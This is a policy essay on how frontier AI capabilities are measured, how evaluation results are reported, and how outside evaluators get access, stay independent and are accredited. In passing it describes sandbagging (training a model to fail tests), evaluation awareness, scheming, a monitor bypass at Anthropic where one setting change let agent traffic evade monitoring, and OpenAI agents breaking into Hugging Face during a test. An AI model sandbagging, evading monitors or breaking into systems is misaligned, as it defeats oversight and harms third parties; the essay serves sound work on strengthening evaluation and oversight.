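But a single scale can hide the ability that matters. A model that is very good at breaking into computers and mediocre at law might get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 avoids this by covering only one field. Scores on the single scale are also fairly imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model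 was above a limit of 155.

Because the index accepts any subset of benchmarks, a developer could submit results mainly from the ones where its model does unusually badly. The developer could also give the model a small token budget or train it to fail certain tests.

Kaplan's figures also have a comparability problem. Anthropic's version of the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and only sparse data connect these to Epoch AI's benchmarks. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another of the notes on the method. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the 149 for o3, just as Anthropic couldn't reproduce OpenAI's loss of 0.902.

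### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and b is 0.7, the model fails half the time on five-hour tasks and succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 41 minutes or less.

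Hours are much easier for an official to understand than nats. But longer tasks usually need more specialist knowledge, as *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out, so the measure mixes length with difficulty. It also depends on which tasks METR chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the organisation expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January and changed the software it used to run them. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A law with a three-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5 before the update and prohibited it afterwards, even though the model had not changed.

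Both estimates for GPT-5 had wide intervals, and each estimate fell within the other's interval. METR also thinks the new tasks are better, but it acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The lack of such criteria matters far more for a legal limit than for a research trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

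If METR had three people do each of 30 tasks that take 27 hours, it would need 2,430 hours of skilled work. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 108 hours in a little over seven months, and the same work with tasks of that length would take 9,720 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. METR could estimate the times instead, as it had already done in January for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. But then the unit of measurement would be partly a guess, and anyone who doubled the estimates for long tasks would lengthen the horizon.

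Longer tasks are also harder to score. A program can check whether code runs, but a week of research may end in a report whose quality experts dispute. If METR keeps to tasks with checkable answers, it will learn less about the open-ended work that matters most for AI research. The measured horizon will depend on who grades the tasks if METR includes open-ended ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed earlier in 2026 that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build the tasks to confirm it.

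### What a shared measure would need

Rival institutions can rely on one another's figures only if the measure has a fixed procedure, private test material, an independent operator and a rule for revision. None of the four measures has all of these yet.

| Measure | Fixed procedure | Private test material | Independent operator | Rule for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, where a law defines what to count | Not needed | No, developers do the sums | Yes in the EU, where the Commission can change the threshold |
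| Perplexity | No, developers use different text | Yes, but each has its own | No | Not yet |
| Epoch's public index | Yes for combining scores, less so for running the tests | For some benchmarks | Yes, though it also uses other people's results | For adding benchmarks, but not for moving a limit |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, within each version | For some tasks | Yes | New versions, but no strict rule for choosing tasks |

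Perplexity would probably be the easiest measure to repair. An independent operator could collect text that no developer had seen, run every model on it and report bits per byte. The procedure would have to specify the stage of training at which models are tested, so that a developer couldn't delay training on code until after the test. It would also have to set how much earlier text a model can read before each prediction, since more context usually makes prediction easier. The operator should avoid text written by any of the models, because a model tends to predict its own writing well.

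The same approach would take more resources for the index and the time horizon, because an operator would have to run finished models through many long tasks and check whether the models failed any deliberately. But these tests would cover the abilities that perplexity leaves out, so an agreement that used only perplexity would still have the gap that Kaplan identified.

Any private text will eventually leak or become out of date. Before replacing it, the operator could run the same models on the old and new texts. If three models scored 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 bits per byte on the old text and 0.84, 0.79 and 0.74 on the new one, a limit of 0.65 should become about 0.69. That assumes the difference stays at 0.04 at the limit, which only models better than any the operator has tested would reach. The parties should therefore agree beforehand how to convert the limit and who decides if the results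 don't fit a simple pattern, because once the results are in, each company will know which answer would let it continue.

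## Reporting a result so that others can use it

Institutions that use a test result depend on what the evaluator reports about the test, and public reports often leave out basic facts. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compiled about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They treated each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one case, and checked whether it included two settings needed to repeat an ordinary test, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agent tests, they also looked for the plan of the run and its limits. At least one of these facts was missing in 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 cases, and no record of an agent test gave the plan or the limits.

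In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average.

Evaluators also publish in incompatible formats. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) counted 31 formats across leaderboards, papers and software logs. They cite two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8 per cent, which differ because two programs ran the test differently. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, the model QwQ-32B scores 76 per cent on one leaderboard and 12 per cent on another for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Readers can seldom notice such a gap, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs have only one source.

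Some gaps arise because developers run different tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones. Meta had reported testing for both but gave no numbers, according to an earlier edition.

The counts in *Evaluation Cards* probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. A setting counts as missing if a developer published it in an appendix but nobody copied it into the collection. The paper also reports that the median benchmark has only three of the 28 documentation fields it should have (10.7 per cent). That figure is low mostly because the database that supplies most of those fields had detailed descriptions of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a description were 93 per cent complete and the rest 11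 per cent.

### What an evaluation card contains

An evaluation card is a web page about a model or a benchmark, assembled by software from existing records. A language model writes the benchmark's description from the original paper and data, and a second program checks it against those sources. The scores and settings come from the *Every Eval Ever* collection, and details such as a model's release date come from public catalogues. Evaluators don't have to fill in a form, which is sensible because manual documentation of this kind has rarely caught on.

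The card specifies exactly what each score refers to. For "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", it specifies that the score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as the company Artificial Analysis reported it. The card then shows whether the record contains the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other sources agree. Researchers can see a list of the missing settings, and officials can choose a plainer version, where they might read that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

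The software's weak point is matching names. One source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4", and the software has to recognise these as the same model. In samples of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it was right for 98.3 per cent of the models but only 77.4 per cent of the benchmarks. If it merges two benchmarks by mistake, their scores will look like conflicting results on one test. An official who sees a conflict should check the original sources before concluding that somebody made an error.

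### The minimum report

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for the International Network, lists what every evaluator should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. In practice, another institution needs about ten facts to use the result.

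Suppose an evaluator tests a fictional model, Kestrel 2, and announces that it "finds 66 per cent of software flaws." A usable report of the same result would contain the following.

| What to report | The Kestrel 2 report |
|---|---|
| Purpose and construct | To estimate what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. The test covers discovering memory errors in open-source programs and producing an input that triggers them |
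| Model version and provider | The version of October 3, running on the developer's own servers |
| Access | Ten working days before release, with safeguards off |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, standard debugging tools, no internet |
| Items and attempts | 300 flaws, each from a different project, with five attempts at each |
| Scoring | A program confirms that the input crashes the faulty version and not the repaired one |
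| Result and uncertainty | 66% of flaws found in at least one of five attempts (95% interval 61% to 71%); 48% success per attempt (43% to 53%) |
| Known failures | The test computer crashed in 30 of the 1,500 attempts, which count as failures. Reviewers read 120 transcripts and found no cheating |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid a fixed fee and read a draft |
| What the result does not show | Whether the model can find other kinds of flaw, use a flaw to break in, or do as well with safeguards on |

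The headline gives an agency little more than a reason to ask for the report. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that finds 60 per cent of such flaws. The report shows that Kestrel 2 is well below that line with one attempt and above it with five, so whether the rule applies depends on how many attempts it allows. The headline suggests only that the rule applies. If the rule allows five attempts, the agency can require the safeguards with some confidence, since the whole interval is above 60 per cent. The crashes don't affect the decision, because the score per attempt would rise by only 2 points even if all 30 crashed attempts had succeeded.

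A bank that wants to scan its own code might be equally misled by the headline. Another evaluator has announced that a rival model finds 55 per cent of flaws with one attempt at each. Kestrel 2 looks 11 points better in the headlines, but on single attempts it is 7 points worse, assuming the other conditions match. The full report gives the bank enough reason to shortlist Kestrel 2, but not to buy it, because the bank would get the model with its safeguards on and might not want to pay for 50 million tokens per attempt.

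The row on known failures is easy to leave out, but in tests of this kind it can change what the score means. For example, NIST has found models in cyber tests crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

A good report can still have a simple headline. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the International Network agree that people without specialist knowledge should be able to understand the main findings, and that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately. For Kestrel 2, the headline could be "Given five tries and no safeguards, Kestrel 2 found about two-thirds of the flaws in a test of one common type." This is longer than the original, but an official who read only the headline would make fewer mistakes with it.

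### STREAM and Every Eval Ever

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other comparison, and the interpretation of the result. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. For example, the minimum on one criterion is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. Full credit requires the score ranges that would count as such evidence, the reasons for them and whether the evaluator set them before the test. In the paper's sample answer, a score below 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test rules out expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score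 60 per cent. A higher score means only that more testing is necessary.

*Every Eval Ever*, from a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, is a common file format that lets software combine results from many places. Each record has sections for the source, model, settings and results, and an optional file for the answers to individual questions. The format requires very little, because a stricter one would have excluded most existing results.

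The format removes some common ambiguities. It records whether a high score is good or bad, since 0.31 might be a fine result on a test of toxic language and a poor one on a programming test. It can also record which kind of perplexity an evaluator used. Batzner and colleagues show that the same loss gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.5 per token or 8.8 per word. If two organisations publish different scores for the same test, the collection keeps both.

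| | STREAM | *Every Eval Ever* | *Evaluation Cards* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One chemical or biological benchmark test in a developer's report | One run of almost any test | A model or benchmark, with the results that others have published |
| Who supplies the information | The developer or evaluator | Contributors, often using conversion software | Software |
| What it requires | Detailed explanations, including what the score means | A few facts, such as the source, the model and the score | Nothing, but it shows the gaps |
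| What happens to secret details | An independent body confirms that it has seen them | The field stays empty | They count as missing |

Many records in the shared format still lack details about how the model was run. When all 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 23 per cent of records give the temperature and 27 per cent identify the service that ran the model. When each record counts equally instead, the share that identifies the service falls to about 2 per cent, because the largest sources omit this information.

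Reed and colleagues, who also helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

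A report that combined the best practices of all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could improve a lot by learning from one another. But none of the three included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

Such omissions can mislead even expert readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test. It had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from several. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, but a warning that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models would have helped.

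Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. The comparison makes Gemini look better than it should on the virology test, though, because the experts had taken the harder version.

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so newer reports may do better. A developer can earn full marks on STREAM by honestly describing a bad test, so a high score does not show that a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of safety, which is partly why they avoid giving grades.

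The International Network hasn't settled how flexible reporting templates should be. A fixed template makes results easier to compare, but according to the Canadian post, too rigid an approach could encourage gaming. A reasonable compromise would be to use a fixed format for the ten facts in the table above and let evaluators choose how to report the rest. Every evaluation has a model version and a number of attempts, but the description of grading has to differ between a multiple-choice test and a week-long agent task.

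### What evaluators should withhold

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, except for three kinds of material. The first is test questions and answers that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon. The second is the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which others could copy. The third is test items that might end up in training data.

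Evaluators can usually publish something in place of what they withhold. For a dangerous dataset, the Canadian post suggests explaining how the evaluators built and checked it, and perhaps adding some invented examples. For a jailbreak, evaluators can send the method to the developer or a government institute and give the public a general description. STREAM includes a sample question about modifying a virus, with the virus's name and all the laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the task calls for a detailed protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

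Commercial secrecy is harder to assess, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a detail is valuable. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer promises to publish evaluation results but also to protect "commercially sensitive information". A scaffold that took months to build may well deserve protection. It is much less clear what a competitor would gain from knowing the temperature or the number of attempts, so secrecy probably explains few of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found.

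SecureBio, a third-party evaluator that specialises in biological risks, has a useful rule for redactions. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio then tells readers whether the removals materially affect its conclusions.

The objection about leaking test items is strongest against publishing answers to individual questions, though those answers are valuable to other researchers. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks, they found that one model's official score on one benchmark came from blank answers, each marked zero, which nobody could have seen from the overall score. But publishing the questions and answers would soon make a private test useless. SecureBio gives developers only overall statistics so they can't train a model on the particular tasks it failed.

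Publishing a single sample question is much less risky, and Reed and colleagues recommend it. The Canadian post recommends withholding a large share of the remaining questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training. According to the post, the right share is still under debate.

An evaluator could also number the questions and publish only whether the model passed each one. Other people could then recalculate the uncertainty or compare two models question by question, though they couldn't check the grading. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to match the numbers to the questions it has seen. In that case, the evaluator should give the numbered results only to readers it trusts.

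### Fuller reports for authorised readers

The usual answer to all three objections is to write more than one version of the report. The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks; and the developer, who may need to know exactly how a safeguard failed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to what developers tell outside evaluators. At the minimum level, a developer would list its safeguards and summarise its own tests, and at the fullest it would hand over complete internal reports and red-teaming transcripts.

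Under STREAM, a developer can get credit for a detail it withholds if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the public report. This seems the best available compromise, but its value depends on what the body says. "We reviewed the methods" is almost useless to a reader. The body could be far more informative, without giving away secrets, by stating that it had read every prompt, rerun 60 of the 300 items and found nothing that would change the result.

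Separate versions can also become an excuse for publishing nothing, as with the US government's framework for covered models. An evaluator that keeps the questions secret can still publish nearly everything in the Kestrel 2 table.

Many people who rely on evaluations will never be authorised readers. Insurers and private buyers are not among the trusted bodies in the Canadian post. They will have only the public report and the independent body's statement, so a buyer should require both in the contract.

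## Who may test: access, independence and competence

A buyer who relies on an outside body's statement about a test needs to know whether that body had enough access, independence and competence. A tester with a sound method can still miss a danger if the developer withholds access to the relevant systems. A tester who hopes for another contract may understate a bad result, and one without the right skills may not recognise it.

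In autumn 2026, the leading US developers agreed to outside assessment of their internal controls, but did not agree on who should do it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on September 29 President Trump signed an accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work. A board committee should oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

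Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. A developer could keep its promise of an outside assessment by giving specialists several months inside the company or by paying a consultant to read its policies for a week.

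### Levels of access

Outside testers have worked with very different kinds of access, and each kind supports different conclusions.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats ordinary customers | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| An unreleased version with safeguards reduced | What a skilled attacker could get out of the model | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test |
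| The model's internal workings | Some signs of awareness that the model doesn't put into words | How the company itself uses the model |
| Confidential records and answers to questions | How the company describes its own controls | Whether the description is accurate |
| Employee-like access to systems and staff | Whether the controls work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

CAISI's pre-release tests often use the second kind of access. METR had greater access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR could publish only the confidential information that the companies approved.

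In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The tester found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting changed the label and let the agent's activity bypass the monitor. Nobody could have found this flaw by testing the model through its public interface, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

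Testing a model only once it is finished can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In an earlier post, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need to look inside models to counter evaluation awareness.

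A standard could match the level of access a tester needs to the claim the tester makes. A tester needs only the public interface to report how often a released chatbot gives medical advice, but needs access like an employee's to conclude that a company would notice an agent misbehaving on the company's computers. The tester's report should also state how long the tester had, since outside reviewers have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

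An evaluation report should also list the requests that the developer refused. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator that reason. A reader would learn more from "OpenAI refused us the logs for June" than from a statement that access was "extensive".

Developers have some reason to worry about their secrets, since an evaluator working on site may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment. Other industries have dealt with similar problems. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect and have read-only access to the banks' systems. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. On-site work can be safer than remote testing, which often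 requires the developer to provide sensitive access over the internet. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to change jobs.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that this access produces useful results. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's office and learn little. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The incident had also produced so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They learned a good deal about the agents' behaviour, but their presence at OpenAI would have been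 poor grounds for trusting any particular conclusion.

Access produces evidence when the evaluator uses it to test a definite claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its design on this idea, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and reporting publicly. The post is about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make:

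1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Somebody would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claims need different evidence. To check the first claim, evaluators could test versions of the model saved during training, which can reveal changes that a test of the finished model would miss. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked on being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. To check the fourth, evaluators could plant 100 known examples of subversive reasoning in the company's logs and count how many the monitors catch.

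A single clear attempt would refute the third claim, but proving it is almost impossible. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and find no attempts, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Over a million sessions by the company's agents, that still allows for up to 1,000 attempts. If the evaluators would recognise only half of all attempts, the limit doubles to 2,000. An honest report would give this upper limit and leave any claim that attempts never happen to the developer.

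A weakness of testing developers' claims is that developers could make only those they expect to pass. Apollo partly deals with this by listing the claims itself. Evaluators would still need some freedom to follow up surprises, because nobody at Anthropic had known to make a claim about the flaw in its monitoring.

### What developers promised and what OpenAI offered

In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access." Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

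The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) followed on September 18, as an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its five conditions cover independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of evaluation organisations such as Transluce and FAR.AI, which would benefit from that access.

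OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas for testing and seven principles, and reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if an attacker could exploit the problem before it is fixed, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

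On November 16, OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with what others had asked for.

| | Forum's conditions | GovAI paper's recommendations | OpenAI's pilot with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior staff who assess similar risks, except customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | The same as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records |
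| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-to-one | Interviews and meetings, possibly internal messaging | Pre-approved staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Duration | Not specified | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports |
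| Permitted redactions | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

The three agree surprisingly well about redactions but differ on access. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are not what most people would understand by "employee-like". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

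OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The point about standards is partly fair, although the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

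Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can check the logs and publish the finding, but if those logs are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from a single employee's mistake or grudge, but it also means that OpenAI may control both ways of confirming an awkward fact.

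In return, Apollo got an important right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can therefore tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how this weakens Apollo's conclusions. A standard should probably require developers to grant this right before requiring anything more ambitious, because it puts very little burden on an honest developer and lets readers discount a report when the access was poor.

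METR may set its own priorities when looking for misbehaviour, but its terms restrict the first phase to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Finding no misbehaviour would be reassuring about that run, but readers would have to decide for themselves how much it implied about the next one.

### Ownership, payment and control of the report

Under the Forum's conditions, a developer may not own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control. The conditions allow a developer to pay for the evaluation itself, which would be hard to forbid while almost nobody else is offering to pay.

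But a payment can depend on the findings even without a clause to that effect. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, of which $6 million comes from one developer. The fee for this year's report is fixed, but the developer could decline to renew the contract, and everyone at the evaluator knows that this would mean dismissing more than half the staff. The Forum asks for funding arrangements that protect such evaluators, but it doesn't specify any. A standard could require evaluators to publish each client's share of their income, or limit that share. A more thorough solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator, so that no developer could punish an unfavorable report by withholding the next fee.

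Goodfire's role at OpenAI shows why the kind of work matters as well as the money. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but help with training a model shouldn't count as an outside check on that training. Desai makes the same point about firms that help to design a company's controls and then assess them.

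Evaluators have some conflict-of-interest rules of their own. Apollo Research, for example, bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. This is sensible, but outsiders have to trust Apollo to apply it. Financial auditing has firmer rules. US law requires senior audit staff to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client, which makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly auditor with a position.

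### Competence and accreditation

Testing laboratories in other fields show their competence through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the source of the "decision rule" for borderline results. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends experts to examine the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods, records and estimates of uncertainty. If the laboratory passes, the body accredits it for particular tests and reassesses it regularly. Accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover measurements of noise.

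Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several of them measure the same thing and compare results. The usual score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread the organisers consider acceptable. Laboratories normally treat a score of up to 2 in either direction as satisfactory and investigate a score of 3 or more. Suppose ten evaluators run the same cyber test on the same downloadable model, with a reference score of 50 per cent and an acceptable spread of 4 points. An evaluator that reports 55 per cent has a z of 1.25, which is satisfactory. One that reports 63 per cent has a z of 3.25 and needs to investigate the cause.

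Most areas of AI evaluation aren't ready for accreditation. In the joint exercise by Singapore and South Korea, there was no reference value to compare scores with, so neither institute could have failed a proficiency test, however far apart their scores were. An accreditation body would first need a settled method to assess the institutes against. It could start with narrower tests that already have a settled method, and with skills that every evaluation needs, such as keeping complete logs, protecting secret test items and calculating uncertainty.

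UK AISI has said that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. This does not rule out accrediting laboratories, because accreditation means only that a laboratory can carry out a given test properly. The danger is that customers will take a report from an accredited laboratory as a certificate of safety.

Accreditation doesn't replace rules on ownership. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality, but it doesn't require them to be independent companies, so a developer's in-house laboratory could be accredited.

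It's also unclear which profession should do the work. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine management controls and supporting evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. Two US bodies, the accountants' institute AICPA and the insurance-related firm AIUC, have begun to offer an established audit of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

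### Laws that require outside assessment

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require a third-party audit of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). The law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with "the requirements of this Section". These include publishing a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

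| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | What the assessor works to |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual audit for large frontier developers | The duties in the law itself, not a separate testing standard |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Annual audit | Rules that a state agency would have written |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No compulsory audit | No audit standard |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators, with exceptions | The code's own requirements for evaluations |
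| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier | Minimum requirements that a new federal office would write |

None of the five names an existing technical standard, mainly because no generally accepted one exists. The consequences are most obvious in Illinois, where an auditor can check whether a developer published a framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. Two companies with very different ideas of acceptable risk could therefore both get a clean audit, and a reader who saw only the word "compliant" could not tell which company accepted more risk.

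California's SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A later law could have an outside evaluator check these summaries, which would be a clearer task than auditing safety in general.

In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, surveys US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. A companion piece from the center describes how the proposals differ. Some would audit particular uses of AI, and others would license private verifiers, create a single testing body, have the government approve models or place evaluators inside companies. The survey also finds little agreement about what the main risks are. That disagreement is a more basic obstacle to an audit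 standard than any shortage of auditors. Bailey wants a national standard for independent audits, partly to stop each state from inventing its own.

### Whether audits protect companies or people

The companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The audit compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An employer could pass it with a tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants or chooses bad employees, and could then tell applicants that an independent auditor had examined the tool.

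The same could happen with frontier models. A developer that has passed an annual audit will cite it to customers, regulators and, after an accident, the court. An audit that covered only the paperwork would still give the developer a defence, even though it did almost nothing for the public.

The small size of the industry adds to the problem. Few organisations can do this work, and they depend on the companies they test for both access and money. Apollo has six people working on one subject at one company. The GovAI paper describes three areas as essential: monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment. Putting a team of six on each area at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 108 specialists. A law that required them all next year would mostly produce new firms with inexperienced staff.

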